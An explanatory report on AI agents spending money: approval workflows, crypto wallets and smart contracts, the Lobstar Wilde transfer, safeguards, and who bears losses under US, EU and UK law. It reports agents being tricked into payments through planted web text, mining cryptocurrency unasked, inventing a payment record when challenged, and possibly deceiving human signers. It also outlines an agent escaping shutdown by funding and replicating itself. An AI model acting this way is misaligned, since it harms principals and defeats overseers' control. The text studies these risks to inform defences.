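If approving the trip takes ten minutes and each of the other approvals takes two, the five requests take 18 minutes. Four Sunday reviews of five minutes each bring the total to 38 minutes. If the assistant asked about all 22 purchases, the approvals would take 52 minutes, but the couple would not need the reviews. If the couple did the shopping themselves at 15 minutes a purchase, they would spend five and a half hours.

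Approving a basket is much quicker than filling one, so the objection is wrong about time, even with constant confirmation. It still has some force, because a grocery order that waits for Maya to leave a meeting can miss its delivery slot, and 22 interruptions are more annoying than five. Schwartz's rule would probably also make him less attentive, as frequent requests did with Anthropic's testers.

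Raising the limit for small goods to $70 would remove the approval requests for two of the three larger purchases, which cost $62 and $66, and save the couple about four minutes every four weeks. The 30-day cap for small goods would have to rise from $100 to about $220 to cover these purchases, which would add $120 to what the agent can lose in a week.

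## Letting an agent hold its own funds or deploy contracts

Every payment by Maya and Tom's agent goes through a card issuer, which can refuse a charge and often reverse it afterwards. An agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet can pay without any such company. The wallet software signs the payment with a secret key. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and the balance, then add the payment to a shared ledger that in practice nobody can edit. If the agent used the wrong address or believed a fraudster, the principal usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

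The blockchain doesn't know what the principal wanted, so any further check has to come from the wallet.

### Who holds the keys

The least safe arrangement is to keep the key in a file that the agent can read. Planted text could get the model to reveal it, and a malicious add-on could copy it. Nobody can cancel a stolen key the way a bank cancels a stolen card, so the principal has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

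It is safer for a wallet company to hold the key. The agent sends the company a payment request, and the company's software signs it only if it meets the principal's rules. The principal then depends on that company, much as a bank's customer depends on the bank.

Principals can also keep the key themselves and sign each payment. This protects the money from the agent but not from the principal's own mistakes. Casa's *Data and Credential Loss* warns that someone who forgets a password or throws away an old hard drive may lose access to the funds. Casa advises avoiding any single point of failure, so that forgetting one passphrase doesn't make a wallet unrecoverable.

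### Contracts that outlast the agent

Suppose a research group wants people to type out 1,000 pages of nineteenth-century ships' logbooks. Its agent could publish a smart contract that holds $2,000 in stablecoins. Two people type out each page independently, and if their versions match, the contract pays each of them $1.

The contract can't read a logbook, so it relies on an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to a blockchain. Here the oracle is a server that compares the two versions and reports a match.

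The contract would keep paying after the agent was switched off, for as long as the server reported matches and the balance lasted. In most cases, not even a contract's author can change its code after publication, so a fault that paid twice for each page would continue until the money ran out.

Contracts can also receive money. If an agent published a faulty or fraudulent investment scheme, strangers could keep paying into it long after the principal had shut the agent down. The principal's spending limit would not protect them, because the money would be their own.

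### From four properties to three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that these tools make an agent's harmful actions unusually hard to stop. In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Their argument rests on four properties of blockchains:

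- Sovereignty: no bank or government stands in the middle with the power to halt a payment or freeze an account.
- Immutability: nobody can erase a payment or a published contract.
- Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses, not the names of the people or agents behind them.
- Trustless exchange: a contract pays automatically when its conditions are met, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other.

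Sovereignty and immutability lead to the first kind of harm, which Marino and Juels call autonomy. Other people may be unable to stop or undo what the agent does. In the example, the pyramid scheme keeps attracting victims and may keep sending the agent money.

Marino and Juels concede that companies still have some control. Many exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, have to identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. Participants in Ethereum have reversed transactions at least once, and some contracts include a way to stop them. However, an agent could choose an exchange that doesn't identify its customers, or use a mixing service to hide where its money came from. It may not need an exchange if sellers accept stablecoins.

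These concessions weaken the argument considerably for a household that uses a large wallet company and a well-known stablecoin, since the wallet company or the stablecoin's issuer could refuse to help a fraudster's agent. They weaken it only a little for a principal who has made a mistake. The issuer decides for itself when to freeze funds, and a blockchain's users are unlikely to rewrite its history to recover $300 that an assistant sent to the wrong address.

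Pseudonymity leads to the second kind of harm, anonymity. Investigators may not be able to trace the pyramid scheme to the agent, or even tell that an agent rather than a person is running it. But anyone can read the ledger, and investigators who follow the money to an exchange may get a customer's name. That works best when somebody cashes out, and an agent that spends its stablecoins on computing may never use an exchange.

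A principal who knows the agent's address can see every payment the agent makes from it on the ledger. This record is more reliable than the agent's own report of its spending. But it is public, so a rival who identifies a research group's address could see which data services the group pays.

Trustless exchange leads to the third kind of harm, automaticity. People may work for a stranger if a contract guarantees payment. They might be honest computing suppliers who don't know their customer is an agent, or criminals pursuing a bounty that stays open after the agent is gone.

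The guarantee is only as reliable as the contract's information, though. A contract can easily confirm that a token has moved from one address to another, but it needs an oracle that both sides trust to confirm that something happened in the outside world. Marino and Juels include this condition in their argument, and it makes automatic payment for most physical crimes harder than their examples suggest.

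### Old harms with a new actor

Marino and Juels call these ways of causing harm "categorically new". They acknowledge the objection that fraud, money laundering and unstoppable contracts are familiar blockchain problems, and that only the actor has changed. They reply that agents can work at a larger scale than people, make mistakes of their own and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as acquiring money.

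The objection is mostly right about the harms, since a victim loses the same savings whether a person or an agent wrote the pyramid scheme. But a human fraudster intends to cheat people and may fear prison, whereas an agent could publish a fraudulent scheme because its principal worded an instruction carelessly. Punishing the principal afterwards might make other principals more careful, but it wouldn't stop the contract.

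The incidents at the start of the paper support only part of its argument. In one, an attacker manipulated an agent called AIXBT into sending about $100,000 in ether. None of the incidents involved an agent publishing a harmful contract, so they are better evidence that agents lose or misuse resources than that agents' contracts will harm strangers for years.

Irreversible harm is reason enough for a principal to set a strict limit, even if the harm isn't new, as a transfer from February 2026 shows.

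### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He told it to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began handing out small amounts of this token to people who asked for help on X.

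SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes a user asking an agent for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent mistakenly sent all of its tokens, roughly 53 million, instead of an amount worth about 4 SOL.

Reports disagree about how much the tokens were worth. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 and Marino and Juels give $450,000. But according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, they were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and rose to about $442,000 only after the story spread. In its own post at the time, the agent also put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars.

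Even $250,000 is more than anyone could have got for the tokens that day. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers.

Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* suggested a decimal error, with the agent sending 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439. Pash said instead that the agent's session had crashed before it could save its recent memory. When he restarted the agent, it still had its personality and long-term notes but had lost its memory of the tokens strangers had given it. It bought a few tokens to give away, checked the balance, treated the whole balance as its new purchase, and sent everything. Pash's explanation fits better, because a decimal error would have emptied the wallet only by coincidence.

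A limit of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the payment whatever the cause. Pash had chosen not to use such restrictions. He advised other developers to give agents desires and a personality instead of telling them what not to do.

The case also shows a weakness in using a small balance as the only limit. Pash put in $50,000, but strangers increased the wallet's holdings to several times that amount. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send tokens to it, so the wallet's rules have to block transfers of any token for which the principal hasn't set a limit.

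Trading in the token earned the agent fees, and by the end of the weekend its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000.

### Why evaluators watch for money

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities treat acquiring money as a warning sign for loss of control, because an agent with money can buy other things it needs, such as computers to run on and the help of people for work that software can't do. Lobstar Wilde paid people about $500 in tokens for tasks such as writing poems and visiting landmarks, after they sent evidence that they had done them. An agent could pay people for harmful tasks in the same way.

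Money could also weaken the principal's simplest means of control. An agent normally runs on computers that its principal pays for, so the principal can stop it by closing the account. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent might escape this dependence. It would first have to support itself, which requires

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C is its total cost over the same period. The cost includes the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can still lose its server, whatever its balance. To survive that, it would have to set up new copies of itself faster than other people shut them down. Finally, it would need to adapt when companies changed their rules to keep it out.

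Each piece of this exists in some form, but there is little evidence that agents can earn a reliable living. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which leading agents completed as few as 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. They also cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that its developer said could run for about $1 an hour, or about $168 a week. Because these are different systems and the second figure may leave out some costs, they don't show that any agent has broken even, but they suggest that falling prices could matter as much as cleverer agents.

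Agents may also acquire resources unasked. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent Alibaba researchers were training mined cryptocurrency on their computers without being told to.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on simplified versions of the steps an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time in early 2023, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Newer models may do better.

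The same report finds that developers are giving agents more financial power. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for agents, and between December 2024 and July 2025 a growing share of the new ones could carry out transactions rather than only read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the tools worked.

This supports a simple rule that an agent's wallet should never pay for the computers the agent itself runs on, though it doesn't mean that a shopping assistant with $20 is about to escape. A research assistant can still buy computing for its calculations through an account that the principal can close.

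### Safeguards and their costs

Marino and Juels propose testing agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency. The tests would check, among other things, whether an agent tends to create fraudulent contracts or hide transactions. They also call for research into adapting existing blockchain safeguards to agents. The table covers six safeguards a principal can consider.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it costs |
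|---|---|---|
| Small funding | The total loss, unless outsiders add money | Frequent top-ups, and work that stops when the balance runs out |
| Keys held by a service | Theft of the key through the agent | Fees, and dependence on a company that could fail or lock the account |
| Several signatures | Payments that the agent makes alone | A person's time, and more keys to look after |
| Delayed transfers | Mistakes that somebody notices during the delay | Slower purchases, and someone has to watch |
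| Wallet rules on payee and amount | Large payments and payments to strangers | Blocked purchases from new sellers; a faulty rule can let money out or lock it in |
| Pause function in the contract | Further payments after a fault appears | Honest users have to wait, and must trust whoever can pause it |

A wallet that requires several signatures works best with a spare key. In a two-of-three wallet, any two of the three keys can approve a payment. The agent holds one key and the principal holds the other two, keeping one offline as the spare, so the agent can't pay alone. If the agent misbehaves or loses its key, the principal can move all the money with the other two. If the principal loses one key, the spare replaces it. The protection disappears if the agent's computer can access two of the keys.

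Like any approval step, the second signature offers little protection if the person signs without checking the payment properly, and Marino and Juels expect that agents might try to deceive people into doing so. The wallet should therefore show the real address and amount rather than rely on the agent's description.

Delays are useful for large transfers but not for two-cent data queries through x402. A wallet could send payments below $1 immediately, up to a daily total, and hold anything larger for 24 hours. The delay protects the principal only if they are alerted when it begins and can cancel the transfer.

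If an agent's wallet holds only $20, the small balance and a rule that blocks every token except the one it holds may be enough protection. Paying a person to sign each transfer could cost more than the wallet holds.

### One contract, from test to release

The research group could release its logbook contract in six steps.

1. A researcher writes down what the contract must do. It pays for each page once, pays out at most $30 in any 24 hours, stops after 90 days and returns the remaining money to the group. Two named people can pause it. The agent then writes the code.
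2. The agent publishes the contract on a test network, a copy of a blockchain where the coins have no value. It tries to break its own rules, for example by claiming payment for the same page twice. The contract pays for page 7 and again for page "007", because the code treats them as different pages. The agent corrects this.
3. A programmer who didn't write the contract reads the code and adds tests. The agent's own tests are likely to miss whatever its code missed.
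4. The agent prepares the final version for the real network. The programmer confirms that it is identical to the version they reviewed, and a researcher provides the second signature needed to publish it.
5. The group puts in $100, enough for 50 pages, and keeps the other $1,900 in its ordinary account. It compares every payment with the typed pages.
6. If the first 50 pages are correct, the group adds $400, and later the rest.

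On the third night, someone uses two addresses to submit blank text for page after page. The two versions of each page match, so the server reports success and the contract pays. After 15 pages, the contract reaches its $30 limit and stops paying. A researcher sees the alert in the morning and pauses the contract before the limit resets.

The contract ran as coded. The fault was in the server, which nobody had tested with blank pages. If the group had put in the full $2,000 with no daily limit, the fraudster could have taken nearly all of it overnight. Pseudonymity made the fraud easier, because the contract had no way to detect that both addresses belonged to one person.

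The group can correct the server without changing the contract. If the fault had been in the contract, the group would have had to publish a new one and move the remaining money, which requires a withdrawal function. But the people typing the pages would then have to trust the group not to withdraw what they had earned, and the main reason to use a contract was to avoid needing that trust.

### When an ordinary account is enough

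The group could have paid for the same work through an ordinary payment account with $100 in it. Each week the server would list the matching pages, the agent would prepare the payments, and a researcher would look at a few pages and approve the batch. The researcher would probably have noticed the blank pages before any money moved. The group also wouldn't have needed a programmer to review a contract, and a proper review could cost more than the $2,000 the contract was meant to pay out.

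An ordinary account with a spending cap is usually enough, because the principal just wants the agent to be able to buy things. Keys and contracts let the agent pay even when every company involved would refuse to process the payment. This is useful to people who can't rely on banks, but most principals would rather have a company that can block a bad payment.

A research assistant has a better case for a wallet than a personal assistant does. Some data services may accept only stablecoins, and a reasonable way to pay them is from a wallet with a small balance, held at a company that enforces a limit per payment. The assistant rarely needs to deploy a contract unless it is researching blockchains, and even then a test network is often enough. A contract that holds real money makes most sense when many contributors live in different countries, have no convenient way to receive ordinary payments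 and have no reason to trust the payer. A person should still sign before the agent deploys it.

The case is weaker for a personal assistant. Someone might send stablecoins every month to a sister abroad who prefers them to a bank transfer. The agent can prepare the payment, and since the address and amount seldom change, the wallet can allow only that payment.

A contract could hold the payment for a second-hand bicycle until the bicycle arrives. But somebody would have to enter into the contract whether the brakes worked, and the buyer and seller might disagree. If a marketplace with staff to settle disputes holds the payment instead, the staff can look at photographs and hear from both sides before releasing the money.

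## When a payment is wrong: stopping the agent and recovering the money

A marketplace that holds the buyer's money can hear from both sides before it pays the seller. With most other payment methods, the seller has the money before anyone notices a mistake. The principal then has to stop the agent from spending more, and try to recover what it has already spent.

The chance of recovering the money depends partly on what went wrong. Suppose a $28 charge for a shirt appears on a card statement. A thief may have taken over the agent and used it to order the shirt. The agent may have ordered it after its principal said not to buy anything. Or the principal may have asked for "a nice shirt", and the agent picked a bright orange one. The principal should respond in much the same way in each case, but the law treats theft, a broken instruction and a vague instruction differently.

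### Five steps after a wrong payment

1. Revoke the agent's access at the payment company, not only in the agent's settings. Apps often enter an account with an access token, which a service accepts as proof of permission. As Luitel explains, the token can keep working whatever the user has since told the agent. The principal should therefore freeze the card, remove the agent in the shop's or bank's own settings, or move the money out of the wallet. If the agent had a password, the principal should change it. They should also notify the company in writing and keep the reply.
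2. Cancel anything that hasn't gone through yet. A shop can often stop an order before it ships. US consumers can stop a scheduled bank debit by telling the bank at least three business days beforehand. A wire transfer calls for an immediate phone call, because the bank doesn't have to cancel it after accepting the order.
3. Save the instructions and logs before deleting or resetting the agent. Anthropic banned Jason Weitzman's account while he was asking for help with gift-card charges, and anyone locked out like that may lose the agent's history. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, since one of Andon's agents invented a payment script when challenged.
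4. Contact the seller. A return is often the quickest remedy, and the principal doesn't have to prove who made the mistake. The goods should stay unused, because wearing the shirt weakens any later claim.
5. Dispute the charge with the bank or card issuer if the seller refuses to help. The principal should describe what happened accurately. If the bank's records point to the principal's own agent, a claim that a stranger made the payment will probably fail, and a deliberately false claim is fraud.

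### Records to keep from the start

Nobody can recreate an agent's instructions reliably after a dispute begins, so the principal needs these records from the first payment:

| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| The original request, with its date | What the principal asked for |
| The limits and permissions in force | Whether the agent exceeded them |
| Each approval, with the screen the person saw | What the person agreed to |
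| The payment software's log | What the agent tried to buy, including refused payments |
| The seller's description, price and return terms | Whether the goods match the offer |
| Notices that ended the agent's access, and the replies | When each company knew |

A legal alert republished by Mondaq warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough, because the record has to show what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, Earp-Thomas (2026) expects companies to win more disputes if their systems can show which instruction the agent followed and which conditions triggered the payment.

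An agent that logs in with its principal's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), so it leaves no separate trail. A card or shop profile that only the agent uses avoids this problem. The principal should keep the records where the agent can't edit them, ideally for at least 13 months, which covers the main deadlines in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

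### Three accurate records of one shirt

Good records can still fail to settle a dispute if no company holds all of them. In Luitel's example of the shirt bought against instructions, the shop, the agent's provider and the payment service each had an accurate record of their own part. The shop may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may identify the same customer differently.

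Matching the records would only show that all three describe the same purchase. The shop received a valid token, so it can show that the agent had access to the account, but it never received the instruction not to buy. The user can prove that the instruction existed, but not that the shop or the payment service should have known about it.

Luitel proposes carrying the instruction along with the purchase:

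1. The provider turns the request into a rule that software can test, such as search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent.
2. The user approves the rule, and the provider signs it. The provider also keeps the user's original words, in case the translation was wrong.
3. A random reference number for the task travels with every request the agent makes.
4. The shop checks the signed rule at the checkout and refuses the order, even though the token would allow it.
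5. Each company stores the reference number in records that reveal any later change.

Signed mandates already do part of this. The scheme would work well for "do not buy" instructions, which software can test easily, but not for matters of taste, such as whether an orange shirt is nice. It also depends on shops refusing orders they could otherwise accept, and a shop that skipped the check would make more sales unless it had to bear the loss.

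### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law has separate rules for consumers' bank transfers, consumers' credit cards, and business transfers and wires. None of them mentions AI agents. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

#### Bank transfers and debit cards

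Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Someone who reports it later can lose up to $500. If the consumer still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they may also lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

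These limits don't apply when the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made the payment. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds their authority. Mondaq's alert describes it as largely settled that the same rule covers a login shared with an AI agent. Until the consumer notifies the bank, they would therefore pay whether the agent broke an instruction or was given a vague one.

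Others see more room for argument. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* points out that an AI agent may not count as a "person" under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The company that provides the agent does count. But a consumer who successfully argued that the agent isn't a person might gain nothing. An unauthorised transfer has to come from "a person other than the consumer", so the bank could then treat the payment as the consumer's own.

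The consumer must also have received no benefit from the payment. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, expects this to be a problem for someone whose agent buys far too much of something, because they did receive the goods. The firm also asks whether that consumer could claim that someone tricked them into giving the agent their details by implying that the agent wouldn't make such purchases.

A consumer's claim to recover stolen money is less clear when the thief works through the agent. The consumer has a good claim if the thief steals the login from the agent and uses it himself, because the consumer never gave it to him. But if the thief plants text on a web page that gets the agent to send him the money, he never has the login, and the bank can argue that the payment came from an agent the consumer had let into the account.

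#### Consumer credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for a thief's charges to $50, and card networks' rules usually reduce it to zero. The limit probably doesn't cover payments by an agent that ignored its instructions, because the agent arguably still appeared to have authority to pay.

The cardholder's better option is to dispute the charge on the grounds that they didn't accept the goods or that the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. They have 60 days to do this after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge, and they don't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation. The issuer must finish within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. A cardholder who sends the shirt back unworn can argue that they never accepted it. Their case is weaker if they asked for "a nice shirt" and the shop delivered exactly the orange shirt in its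 picture.

Sellers worry that buyers who regret a purchase will claim the delivery failed. Mondaq's alert adds that a seller with too many disputes may face penalties or lose its payment processor.

A research assistant's principal often has less protection, because the right to dispute a faulty purchase doesn't cover business credit. A charity that bought a useless dataset on a business credit card would have to rely on its contract with the vendor and the card network's refund procedures.

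#### Business transfers and wires

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, covers business transfers and wires. Under Article 4A, a business usually bears the loss if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the original version of the alert on Mondaq, explains that the procedure must also be commercially reasonable.

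The business can shift the loss back to the bank if it proves that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or from anyone who gained access through a source it controlled. This exception will seldom help a business whose own agent leaked the login.

The table gives the likely results under all three rules, assuming that the principal reports the problem promptly.

| Payment | A thief used the agent | The agent broke an instruction | The agent followed a vague instruction badly |
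|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank transfer or debit card | The bank bears most of the loss if the thief used a stolen login; the consumer may bear it if he tricked the agent | Usually the consumer | The consumer |
| Consumer's credit card | The issuer or the seller | The seller, if the cardholder can show non-acceptance; otherwise the cardholder | The cardholder, unless the goods differ from what the seller promised |
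| Business transfer or wire | Usually the business, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Usually the business | The business |

These rules don't settle whether the agent's provider has to compensate the user, which depends on their contract and on general legal principles applied case by case. According to Mondaq's alert, the facts that matter are what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The user usually controls only the first, so they should save a record of what they told the agent.

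### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed way. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a lost or stolen card was used, the customer may have to cover up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, and more if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Customers must report the payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest.

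A bank can't necessarily prove that a customer consented to a payment just by showing that someone used the right credentials. This helps the customer if a thief takes over their agent, though the bank may argue that giving the agent the login was grossly negligent. If the agent broke an instruction, it is less clear whether the customer consented, because they chose to let it make payments. If the instruction was vague, the customer has little basis for a claim against the bank.

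For the shirt, consumer law is more useful than payment law. EU and UK consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter who chose the shirt. The exceptions include goods made to order, food that spoils, and digital content once the buyer has agreed to an immediate download. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

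The UK also makes a credit card company jointly responsible for a seller's breach of contract when an item costs more than £100 and up to £30,000. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. This rule protects people who were themselves deceived, and it isn't obvious that it covers a customer whose agent was deceived.

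British retailers have the same worry as American ones. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that shoppers may blame an agent for purchases they later regret, and suggests that retailers ask their payment companies what evidence of authorisation to keep.

### What the companies' own terms add

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) apply to shopping agents that both the customer and Target have approved. The customer can revoke an agent's access in their Target account, and must promptly tell both Target and the agent about any activity outside the agent's permissions.

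Target's wording on responsibility is inconsistent. In one place, Target treats an agent's actions as authorised if they fall within the permissions the customer approved, but in another it treats every purchase by an authorised agent as authorised. A customer whose agent broke an instruction would rely on the first version. Target also promises to consider the permissions in force at the time and any evidence of authorisation. The customer may not need to argue over authorisation if the goods can be returned. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that, according to a Target spokesperson, goods bought through Google's Gemini remain eligible for return under the standard policy.

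The banks' terms are stricter. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that from November 24 the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. National Law Review adds that customers use agents at their own risk and that the bank accepts no duty to monitor what the agents do.

Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers also have to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until the bank hears from them. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said this is because customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop, but it carries on.

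Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for payments by anyone they had appointed to use the account, including payments the customers "did not want or intend". Customers remained responsible until they had told the bank and given it a reasonable opportunity to act. But a customer who dismisses a human assistant can usually be confident that the assistant knows about the dismissal.

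Citi updated its user agreement in November to make customers who give an outside agent access responsible for what it does, even if it makes a mistake or someone hacks it, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The change doesn't increase customers' liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. National Law Review reports that JPMorgan Chase will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own from January 1, 2027.

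These terms can't take away a US consumer's protection under Regulation E, and the official commentary doesn't let a bank make a consumer liable for more because they were careless. So a Citi customer may still have a claim if a thief steals their login from an agent. The terms matter more when the agent broke an instruction or the instruction was vague, because the law already gives the customer less protection in those cases.

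#### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express has promised to pay for some mistakes itself. It announced the cover in April 2026 for a future date, so cardholders should check whether it has begun and read the full terms. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026), the main conditions are:

- The cardholder uses a US credit card issued by American Express.
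- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its software for agent payments.
- American Express has received from the agent a purchase instruction that the cardholder confirmed.
- The purchase differs from that instruction.
- The cardholder has started a return with the seller, where that is possible.

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused directly. American Express can refuse a claim if nobody can verify the instruction, and it can change the terms at any time.

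A cardholder who confirmed an order for a blue shirt and received a red one would have a good claim. One who asked for a "nice" shirt and received an orange one probably would not, because "nice" is subjective. A cardholder who told the agent not to buy a shirt might not qualify either, because they never confirmed a purchase and the agent may therefore have had no instruction to send American Express.

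### Proposals for closing the gaps

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop technical standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the shop and the payment service. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

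NIST published a draft concept paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026 and was reviewing comments on it in August. In the draft, NIST asks how an agent can prove its authority and connect that authority to a person. The proposed work would start with agents inside organisations, which have more control over the systems involved, so it fits a university's research assistant better than a personal assistant shopping at an outside store. NIST may address public-facing and individual agents later.

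ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for agent shopping on September 22, 2026. They complained that liability is allocated unclearly and inefficiently, and that disputes leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The complaint is fair, though banks would also benefit if AI providers joined the disputes and shared the losses. The principles don't change anyone's legal rights.

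The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts, which could provide evidence about choices that a budget does not settle. PYMNTS describes it as a way to show which decisions the shopper approved and which the agent made alone. The record would show if an agent accepted a non-refundable fare without asking, but it would not establish who pays for the fare. The protocol is a technical system rather than a law, so it helps only if the companies in a purchase use it.

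### Who should pay?

Mastercard asks whether the shop, the agent's developer or the user should pay when an agent buys the wrong pair of briefs. JPMorgan's head of merchant services, Mike Lozanoff, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet". One approach is to assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, unless that party couldn't afford to cover it.

The user can prevent some mistakes by giving clear instructions, setting a low limit and reading the list of payments. If users never had to pay for mistakes, some would stop taking these precautions, and others would blame the agent whenever they changed their minds about a purchase. But a user can't inspect the model or change how it behaves, and a household that can absorb a $28 mistake may be ruined by one of $40,000.

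The agent's provider has the user's instruction and can put a check between the model and the payment. It also sees errors across many users, so it can find a fault that each user sees as bad luck. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports.

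Providers can also spread the cost of losses across all purchases. Suppose agents break an instruction in one of every 1,000 purchases, and the average loss is $50. Covering those losses would cost five cents per purchase. At the same error rate, covering a $40,000 transfer would cost $40, so the provider would have good reason to ask a person to confirm it first.

The objections to making providers pay are mostly practical. A small company could go bankrupt after one widespread fault, and someone who runs a free model on their own computer has no provider to claim from. Providers might require so many confirmations that people stop reading them. Insurance would help with bankruptcy, and a refund limit could keep the insurance affordable, but users would then bear part of the largest losses.

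Sellers can describe their goods honestly, check mandates and accept returns. They should pay when they mislead an agent or ignore a limit they received. Making them pay when an agent breaks an instruction they never saw would prevent few errors. Large sellers can shift such losses to the agent's provider by contract, but Mondaq's alert notes that smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so.

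Banks can usually afford the loss and can stop some unusual payments, but they seldom know what the user told the agent. If they had to cover every mistake an agent made, they would probably block agents or charge all their customers for the errors of a few. They have a stronger duty once a customer has told them to stop an agent, because they are then often best able to prevent the next payment.

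These considerations favour assigning the loss differently for each kind of mistake. After a theft, the bank or card issuer should refund the customer quickly. If the login was stolen from the provider, the bank or card issuer should then recover the money from the provider. The provider should also pay when its agent breaks a recorded instruction. The user should normally bear the cost of a vague request, less whatever they can recover under the seller's return policy. A provider could dispute claims by calling almost any instruction vague, so it should have to show that the agent's interpretation was reasonable. It has the logs and could have made the agent ask for clarification.
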